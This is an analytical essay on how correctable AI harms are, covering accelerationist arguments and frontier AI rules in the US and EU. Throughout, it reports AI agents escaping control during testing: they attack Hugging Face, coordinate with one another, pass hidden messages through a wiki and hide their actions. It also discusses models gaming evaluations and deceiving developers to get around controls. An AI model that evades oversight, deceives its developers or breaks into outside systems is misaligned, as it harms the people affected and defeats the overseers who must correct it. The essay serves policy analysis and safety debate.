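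People have not permanently lost control of an AI system. Booth reports that observers called the attack on Hugging Face the first real case of AI escaping human control, but the loss of control was temporary because OpenAI could still switch its models off. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also broke into real systems during tests, Sabin reports, but people still control those models too.

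Someone who trusts in later correction could fairly count these incidents as successes, because developers lost control of their models, regained it, and learned something. A sceptic would reply that OpenAI overlooked or dismissed the signs for weeks, and that a more capable system might use such a delay to put itself beyond its developers' control. Both points seem right. The incidents are useful warnings, but how quickly developers recovered from them is weak evidence about models that are much better at avoiding detection.

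Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes that risk worse. Still, the Hugging Face incident ended because one company controlled the models. If a downloaded model started a similar incident, its developer would be unable to shut it down.

People could also lose control gradually. Companies and governments might hand more and more decisions to AI systems, each time for a good reason, until they no longer had the staff or knowledge to resume making those decisions themselves. Nobody would notice a single moment when the change became irreversible. The protest over GPT-4o was a very mild example of this difficulty, since the developer could switch the model off but found reasons not to.

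### Reversibility in official criteria

Some developers already consider reversibility in the rules they follow. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company deals with AI abilities that could cause severe harm. The April 2025 version prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

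These criteria resemble Thierer's exception but are less demanding in one important way, because a risk has to be plausible rather than highly probable. The requirement that a risk be new tests for marginal risk. The requirement that it be measurable is more troubling, since a danger that nobody knows how to test for could be the hardest to correct. OpenAI partly addresses this by keeping a separate list of dangers that need more research.

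OpenAI's framework also counts a harm as severe only if it causes thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The images that Grok produced would probably not qualify, although their victims can't undo the harm. The framework therefore covers harms that are both irreversible and catastrophic, and OpenAI has to handle smaller permanent harms in other ways.

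The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists features that can contribute to a systemic risk, including harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, spreads quickly, or tends to set off further harms. A risk can qualify as systemic even if its harm is reversible. The Code also names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

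According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before they release open-weight models, because these models are hard to monitor afterwards. But neither the Code nor OpenAI's framework specifies how much stricter a developer should be when it can't take a model back. Tse and colleagues observe that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, and their own framework is an early attempt to do so.

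The table applies the five steps of correction to each kind of harm. The entries are rough judgements about a typical case.

| What people must correct | Notice | Trace | Decide | Reach every copy or user | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model's behaviour | Easy if the change is sudden | Usually easy | Can be quick | Easy | Partial |
| Dependence on a model | Slow | Fairly easy | Hard, because withdrawal hurts users | Easy if hosted | Possible, but costs rise with time |
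| Content that has spread | Easy if public | Easy if public | Often slow | Impossible | Partial |
| Agents' actions in outside systems | Often late | Hard | Can be quick | Easy while the developer can switch them off | Depends on the action |
| Dangerous knowledge | Hard | Hard | Can be quick once someone notices | Impossible | Possible only before someone uses it |
| Released or stolen weights | Hard | Hard | Too late to withdraw them | Impossible | Better defences can limit the harm |
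| Lasting loss of control | Possibly too late | Hard | May no longer be up to people | Probably impossible | Probably impossible |

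## How do AI accelerationists answer the objection?

AI accelerationists want faster AI development and reject calls to slow down until its dangers are better understood. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". This goes further than permissionless innovation, whose supporters ask governments only to allow new technology, not to speed it up. Accelerationists need an answer to the harm that would be hardest to correct, a lasting loss of human control.

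### Three kinds of accelerationist

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces its public launch to a May 2022 post by a user called Beff Jezos. Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, identifies him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked at Google X and then founded the computing company Extropic.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the movement's early statement, argues from physics that the universe favours forms of matter that get better at capturing energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism all grew out of this tendency. It says that markets adapt by trying many things and keeping what works, while regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system and make society less able to adapt by suppressing variety. It concludes that people should trust the process and speed it up.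 The notes also profess no particular allegiance to biological life, and some in the movement expect intelligence to move into machines so that it can spread to the stars.

The physics gives no reason to adopt the policy, just as gravity gives architects no reason to help buildings fall. The point about variety is more serious, and Wildavsky made a similar one. But natural selection improves a population by letting the worse variants die, and competition works similarly because other firms carry on when one goes bankrupt, whereas humanity has only one civilisation to experiment with. Anyone content to see machines replace people doesn't regard human extinction as the loss that others fear, so their confidence shouldn't reassure the rest of us.

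Andreessen's manifesto lists Beff Jezos among its "patron saints", but its argument is mostly economic. Andreessen believes that technology is the only lasting source of growth and that markets direct it better than planners can. He counts "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the bad ideas behind a sixty-year campaign against technology.

The third kind comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In *My techno-optimism*, an essay responding to Andreessen (Fortune, 2023), Buterin agrees that delaying technology is very harmful, but he considers AI fundamentally different and worth unusual care. He calls his alternative "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, or perhaps decentralised or differential (Unchained). He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they threaten, such as vaccines and secure software. This resembles Bostrom's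 advice to favour protective technologies, but without the surveillance.

Buterin and Verdon still disagree. In April 2026 they debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, in a podcast episode called *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*

### Is there only one chance?

The strongest claim against accelerationism comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can safely test an AI system only while it is too weak to overpower humanity, but the engineers' methods have to keep working once a system is strong enough to do so, and no earlier test reproduces that situation. People may fail with many weaker systems and learn from each, but if they fail to control a superintelligence, it will prevent them from trying again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem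 to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but mostly can't repair after launch.

One reply is that AI progress is gradual. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the one before, the last system that people can test safely will be much like the first one that could escape. Most faults would appear first in weaker systems, and developers who release AI in steps would learn how it behaves outside the laboratory. Other AI systems of similar strength could also help contain one that went wrong. Buterin adds that people have usually used each new generation of technology to solve the problems caused by the previous one, as they did with smog and the ozone layer.

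Gradual progress makes the decisive step smaller but doesn't remove it, just as water that rises a centimetre a day still overtops a dam on some particular day. A slow pace helps only if somebody measures progress accurately, and an AI system that can tell when people are testing it may distort the measurement. Smog and CFCs also gave people decades to respond. Other AI systems may fail to contain a dangerous one, because copies of one model share the same faults, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July worked together.

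How much researchers can learn about stronger AI systems from weaker ones depends on how similar the two are. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little about aligning powerful AI, because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently by themselves. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. That supports the gradualists, but if the models of 2023 were such a poor guide to those of 2026, today's models may also be a poor guide to a superintelligence.

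Yudkowsky and Soares seem right that a failure could be final. Their argument is weaker if they infer from this that the first attempt will almost certainly fail, since whether it fails depends on how much people learn beforehand.

### Speculation, lives and rivals

Many accelerationists answer that an AI catastrophe is speculative. Andreessen says he believes in neither utopia nor apocalypse, but he doesn't argue against any particular account of how AI might cause an apocalypse.

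*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, defines "speculative" more exactly. A risk is speculative if its true size might be zero and research could settle whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

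Narayanan and Kapoor are not accelerationists, and their definition doesn't help the accelerationist case. If research can show whether a danger is real, waiting for the result has option value. Astronomers responded to the asteroid by taking more measurements, and nobody treated the uncertainty as proof of safety.

Accelerationists have a better objection to the use of probabilities. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or a precise model of them, so estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for, say, a duty to report accidents, but not to assume that the risk is negligible.

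Andreessen's second answer is that "any deceleration" of AI will cause deaths, and he calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Delay can kill, but by saying "any" he rules out comparing those deaths with the ones that caution might prevent. Amodei largely shares his belief about delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still wants to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. To show that he is wrong, an accelerationist would have to argue that the risk is small or that the extra time wouldn't reduce it.

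The third answer is that rivals will build powerful AI anyway. Andreessen warns that technologically weak democracies lose to autocracies, and Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build it first. This seems a strong argument against one company or country stopping alone for long. It is a weaker argument against a leading country slowing down, because that country could use part of its lead to work on safety. And winning the race gives a country no advantage if nobody can control the system it builds.

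Rivals may also have more reason to be cautious than the argument assumes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because an unsafe reactor mainly harms the country that built it. They expect accidents with ordinary AI products to mainly harm the country that built them too. An AI agent that breaks into computers abroad fits this pattern less well, though a government would still have reason to prevent an agent from attacking its own country.

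### Better AI as a defence

Buterin's case depends on the balance between attack and defence. Narayanan and Kapoor share some of his optimism about defence. A software company can use AI to find flaws in its own code before attackers do, and Google has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. If governments restrict AI, criminals may train their own models while defenders have none.

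In July, safeguards meant to hinder attackers also hindered a victim, as Buterin might have predicted. The safeguards on American models led Hugging Face to investigate the attack with a Chinese one. The technology newsletter Platformer reports that the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open defensive tools, although Platformer considers it mainly a lobbying effort.

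But the Chinese model helped Hugging Face understand an attack that had already succeeded. Better defensive AI would not have prevented the attack if people had ignored its alerts, as OpenAI's staff ignored an earlier alert.

The argument also supports much less acceleration than Andreessen wants. It justifies speeding up vaccines, software repair and tools for supervising AI, but not making every model more capable as fast as possible and hoping that defenders benefit most. It is more convincing for misuse than for loss of control, because defenders who rely on AI for protection have to be able to trust it.

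### The danger of central control

All three kinds of accelerationist fear that somebody will use AI safety as a reason to take control of everything. The e/acc notes warn that a hierarchy fails when the people at the top become corrupt or get bad information. Andreessen cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that planners can't gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Buterin complains that both accelerationists and their opponents have too many plans that give a few people "extreme and opaque power".

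The accelerationists' best argument is that the remedy could itself be irreversible. A world authority with a monopoly on advanced AI could be as hard to remove as the danger it was created to prevent. Tabarrok raised the same worry about global surveillance.

However, most proposals for slowing AI call for much less than such an authority. An elected legislature can repeal a law that requires safety tests. Racing ahead could also concentrate power. A handful of companies already lead the field, and if one of them built a far more capable system than anyone else, that company might become as hard to remove from power as a dictator.

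Buterin, an accelerationist, has tried to design a control that would be harder to abuse. In proposals from January 2025, he suggested starting with legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, the most powerful AI computers would need fresh signatures every week from several international bodies to keep running. According to Bitcoinist, this would let the world cut its computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Requiring several signatures makes it harder for one government to seize control, but the bodies would still have enormous power.

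### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, by which they mean acting before a harm occurs so that people can limit the damage when it does, so it combines ex ante and ex post controls. They do not recommend it to make AI advance faster. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, and worry more about inequality, surveillance and concentrated power than about a rogue superintelligence.

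Accelerationists answer the fear of uncontrollable AI by arguing that organisations don't give important work to unproven systems. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible took the order literally and stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Accelerationists acknowledge that an AI system might behave well only until it gained power, but they regard this as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

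AI accelerationists reject what they call nonproliferation, which includes requiring licences to build powerful AI and banning open-weight models. They think such rules would be impractical to enforce as training gets cheaper, and would leave everyone dependent on a few models. A flaw in one of those models could then affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Windows.

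Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and compulsory accident reports, would help whatever AI turns out to be like. They admit that others could backfire. Open releases, for example, spread power and help defenders but would make a superintelligence harder to control. They suggest going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect, but a government that changes course can stop only future releases.

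The attack on Hugging Face tested their view. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers are still building and testing AI. They also said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

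The first admission weakens their original argument more than they acknowledge. In that argument, the paperclip robot never reaches the factory because its owner tests it first. But OpenAI's agents did their damage during the test, before any customer could reject them.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. They stand between computer security specialists, who mostly blame carelessness, and AI safety researchers, who mostly blame a failure to give AI the right aims. They argue that known methods would have stopped this attack, but that more capable agents will need better ones. They therefore want more spending on "control", meaning measures that limit what agents can do even if their aims are bad, and want companies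 to be liable for what their agents do.

### The call to slow down

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development. He said AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and this progress could outrun people's ability to control AI. The Hugging Face attack had also shown him what a group of badly aligned agents might do with greater abilities. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

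He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, but outlined a law that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

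Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the September essay, which made the worry harder to dismiss as an outsiders' obsession. Many critics still called it a panic. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that AI is a tool with many separate uses and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with each of them. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who pointed out that no law exempts AI. But Khan also wrote that officials should pursue new efforts alongside the old laws. And existing law works largely by punishing people after harm occurs, which is the approach that the objection disputes.

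Other critics distrusted the people giving the warnings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is dangerous but observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls the executives' warnings a misdirection that hides their reluctance to regulate themselves. Barrett writes that if Amodei thinks companies should slow down, he should start with his own. These are fair complaints about who should decide, but the warnings could be self-serving and still be true.

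Grossman (2026) argues in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that visions of apocalypse distract people from harm that AI is already doing, often because somebody trusted it too much. He blames the US military's over-reliance on AI for the bombing of an Iranian school that killed more than 100 children. Those deaths are irreversible too. But governments can investigate such failures while preparing for worse ones, and limiting what people let AI do unsupervised would help with both.

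Amodei also faced criticism from people more worried about AI than he is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### Did the warnings come in time?

The summer's events support the view that people can survive and learn from the errors of AI at its present level. Nobody was hurt, and both companies changed how they work. Hugging Face improved its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, any day of the week. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the security company Malwarebytes, and adopted tighter limits on internet access and mandatory monitoring of its most capable agents' written reasoning. Even critics of the alarm accepted that something had gone wrong. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular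 but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objected to a viral description of the agents as "secret AI civilizations" but agreed that companies needed to test AI much more safely.

The warnings came early enough to prevent the attack, but OpenAI's staff didn't act on them in time. Political responses took even longer. Amodei's outline of a law appeared about six months after the first signs in May, and it has no legal force. If his estimate of six to 12 months is roughly right, governments could need all of that time just to agree on rules. The estimate is only one person's judgement, but the comparison shows why legislators may need earlier warnings than engineers do.

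Another weakness of the continuity hypothesis is that people caught these agents partly because they were bad at hiding, so the evidence would leave out agents that hid well. The case for learning from errors is therefore good for the next few models if they resemble today's, but it weakens as AI gets better at hiding and the time between generations shrinks.

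## Which AI rules act before harm, and which only after it?

To get earlier warnings, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. None of these laws requires a developer to get a model approved before releasing it, so a supporter of permissionless innovation could accept much of what they contain. The table sorts the main controls on frontier AI, including one that Congress has not passed, by when they act.

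| Control | When it acts | Steps of correction it can speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans (three states) | Before release | Noticing, because outsiders know what to check |
| Incident reports (three states and the EU) | Mostly after harm | Tracing and deciding |
| Independent audits (Illinois, from 2028) | Before or after harm | Noticing |
| Power to withdraw a model (EU) | Before or after harm | Deciding, and reaching every user of a hosted model |
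| Limited release (a developer's own choice) | Before general release | Noticing, and fixing other people's software in advance |
| Ban on superintelligence (proposed) | Before development | None, because it aims to prevent the harm altogether |

### The three state laws

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they put most duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

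The laws also have virtually identical definitions of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

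This definition depends on the size of a harm and ignores whether it can be repaired, so, like OpenAI's framework, it probably excludes the images Grok produced. It also excludes slow harms like that of leaded petrol, however large, because they don't come from a single incident.

The laws differ more in their deadlines and penalties. The details for the other two states come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

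| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
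| Independent audits | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Each large developer writes its own safety plan, and the state can fine it for breaking that plan. This acts before harm, but a careless company could write an undemanding plan and follow it, or break a good plan without anyone finding out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to detect violations. Illinois's audits should help. The auditor can have no financial stake in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. But the auditor checks whether the company meets the law's requirements for a plan, which let the company choose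 its own safety thresholds.

The fines are small enough that bad publicity may worry a developer more. Anthropic's revenue was about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so a $1 million fine would equal about 16 minutes of revenue.

New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate there without filing a disclosure statement, which covers matters such as who owns the company and whom to contact. Filing differs from obtaining a safety licence because officials don't assess whether the company's models are safe.

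### What counts as an incident

Under all three laws, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control of a model, only if it leads to death or injury. The developer must also report any harm that results when a catastrophic risk comes true. The only incident it must report even if no harm results is a model deceiving it to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it is exempt.

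If a thief copied a frontier model, these laws would not require the developer to tell anyone until somebody was hurt. An early warning would be especially valuable here because nobody can recall stolen weights.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) would have required developers to report the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting without a user's request, whenever the event was evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Fines could have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The governor then negotiated a replacement with lawmakers,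 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the new text dropped these provisions. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before signing SB 53, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

One reason to prefer the narrower list is that developers who had to report every odd action by a model might overwhelm officials with trivial reports, as happened at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before Three Mile Island. But learning by trial and error depends on near misses, and the states have left most of them off the list.

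The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody and did limited damage. Under the present laws, OpenAI would have to report a similar attack only if its agents had also deceived the company in the way the laws specify, and its lawyers could argue that they hadn't. New York's original text would have covered such an attack much more clearly, both as a model acting on its own and as a failure of controls.

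### What a deadline can speed up

The time limit for reporting an incident starts only when the developer knows, or has reason to believe, that one has happened, so it doesn't help the developer notice the incident. If the Hugging Face attack had counted as an incident that OpenAI discovered on 21 July, when it identified its own models as responsible, the company would have had until 24 July to report it under a 72-hour rule and until 5 August under California's rule. Both time limits would have started after the weeks in which OpenAI's staff overlooked or dismissed the signs.

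Both deadlines also come too late for a harm that spreads as fast as Slammer. A harm that doubles every day grows eightfold in 72 hours and nearly 33,000-fold in 15 days, so New York's shorter deadline matters a great deal for harms that take days to spread but little for those that take minutes or years.

Either deadline could help greatly when a company knows about a slow harm and keeps quiet, as 3M did for more than twenty years. But a rule that applies only after someone is injured would also have failed to cover 3M's early blood tests.

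All three states plan to publish only anonymised summaries of the reports, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Officials can pass reports to other parts of government sooner. Secrecy may make companies more candid and keep attackers from learning about flaws, but another developer with the same fault in its systems might wait a year or more to hear about it.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

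*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also ask for safeguards if its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can use these powers before any harm occurs. It may talk to the provider first, and can make any safeguards the provider offers legally binding.

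Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with yearly revenue of $30 billion, that could be $900 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes that the EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

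The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with particular incidents. The requests had gone to more than 30 providers, mostly ones that were not already in informal contact with the regulator. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the summer's incidents as the first test of the rules. The Commission does not appear to have recalled a model yet.

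The Commission may struggle to judge when to use its powers under the EU AI Act. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The Commission also depends on companies to tell it what has happened. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had led its work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which is harder to check than a fixed number of hours. When OpenAI reported that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, the Commission would not say when it had received the report.

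A provider can quickly withdraw a hosted model from European customers, but it can't retrieve weights it has already published. If the Commission ordered a recall of an open-weight model, companies that obey the law might stop using it in their products, which would reduce accidental harm, but criminals and foreign governments could keep their copies. The Commission's power is therefore of little use for open-weight models unless the Commission uses it before the provider publishes the weights.

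The power also applies to models on the European market. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so withdrawing OpenAI's products from European customers would not have stopped them.

### An American order to suspend access

The United States has no law like Article 93, but its government came close to recalling a model in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) attributes the order to the Commerce Department. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching both off for every customer.

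This shows how quickly a government can carry out the fourth step of correction when a company hosts its own model. The decision is harder to assess. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the danger, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and it found that other public models could identify them without any bypass. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government may have known more than it disclosed.

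The suspension was reversible. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to Cornelißen. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the government could not have cut off access to the model.

### Limiting a release in advance

Anthropic had earlier restricted a model without being ordered to. In April 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release to everyone, so it gave the model to selected organisations first to let them find and repair flaws in their own software. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but expressed less confidence that Mythos had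 made flaws much easier to find.

Anthropic's decision gave time for the fifth step, repair, before the harm began. Two months is long enough to patch a lot of software. The decision also left Anthropic free to change its plans. The limited release resembles the small trial in the worked example. This approach suits hacking better than most dangers because defenders can use the same model to remove the weaknesses that attackers need.

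But the public was relying on one company's judgement. Winter and Bullock (2026) observe in *Radical Optionality* that releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal. A rival under more commercial pressure might have done it. The precautions also did not settle whether Fable was safe. Anthropic, the American and British governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards before the June release, but American officials still ordered the suspension three days later.

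### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid strict rules on AI for now but to spend almost without limit on preparing to make them. Governments would hire experts, test models, collect confidential reports, protect whistleblowers and help companies guard their model weights against theft. If AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, they argue, a measure is worth funding even if it has a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing. They think building this capacity would take years, so a government that started only once the danger was obvious would be too late.

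The argument for holding back on rules is that governments predict technology badly. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. State laws that set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations could become outdated in the same way. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update definitions.

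The plan's main weakness is that a government that is only preparing can't stop an irreversible step. A developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model while officials were still hiring people to evaluate it. By the reasoning in the worked example, waiting to decide whether to regulate is worthwhile only if regulation could still prevent the harm when the decision is made.

Winter and Bullock would reply that strict rules are also hard to reverse, and that better security for weights keeps more choices open. They also suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only after a specified trigger, and these seem the best answer. A legislature could decide now that a developer may not publish a model's weights if tests show that the model gives a certain level of help with biological weapons. The rule would restrict nobody if no model reached that level, and nobody would have to draft it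 in an emergency. But it would still be a substantive restriction passed before harm, and someone would have to choose the level in advance.

Critics of government power worry that officials with new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the officials, and that most of the measures in their proposal only gather information. They leave out wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them.

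### Regulating development itself

In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (2026), MacCarthy and Beier argue that rules should apply before AI models are released. They say the summer's incidents exposed a gap, because the models did their damage while companies were still testing them. They cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong. They want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientifically based protocols for AI research.

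State law only lightly regulates AI models before their release. Large developers must plan for the risks of using their own models internally, and in California they must send officials a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. But they don't have to publish a report on a model until they release it.

A rule can control how a company contains a test without forbidding the test, as the early rules for recombinant DNA did. This is a reply to developers who could object that tests are how people find dangerous abilities, so rules that make testing slower or more expensive might leave more dangers undiscovered. Officials know less than developers about how to run an experiment safely, but they could start by requiring the known methods that Kapoor and Narayanan think would have stopped OpenAI's agents.

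MacCarthy and Beier add that a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. A common rule would remove that disadvantage within one country, but not between countries. They also warn that no container is perfect, and that a sufficiently capable model might escape the best one available. Their proposal would therefore be much better at preventing careless accidents with today's models than at defending against a superintelligence.

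### Banning superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to R Street Institute, the bill would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. It would also direct the government to seek international safety agreements. The bill is the most purely preventive control discussed here, because it doesn't rely on any of the five steps of correction.

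Thierer and Thielman's objections about growth, security and government power would apply to almost any ban. A more specific problem with the indefinite pause is that it has no test for ending it, so it could outlast its purpose. Meanwhile, countries outside any agreement could continue the paused work.

A supporter of the pause could reply that Congress can repeal a law it regrets, but people may be unable to switch off a superintelligence. That is a good reason to treat superintelligence differently from other AI, and the argument would be more persuasive if the pause came with published conditions for lifting it. The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer, since a ban in one country might only change who builds superintelligence first.

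The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it, though its sponsors can introduce it again.

### The federal position

The federal government has no general law on frontier AI. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made developers report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Officials abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

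Trump's administration has also tried to limit state AI laws. In 2025, Congress considered stopping states from enforcing them for up to ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That December, a White House order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money. One national standard would be simpler for companies than fifty different ones, but Winter and Bullock argue that Congress should set that standard before it cancels the state laws, because it passes so few bills that a gap could last for years.

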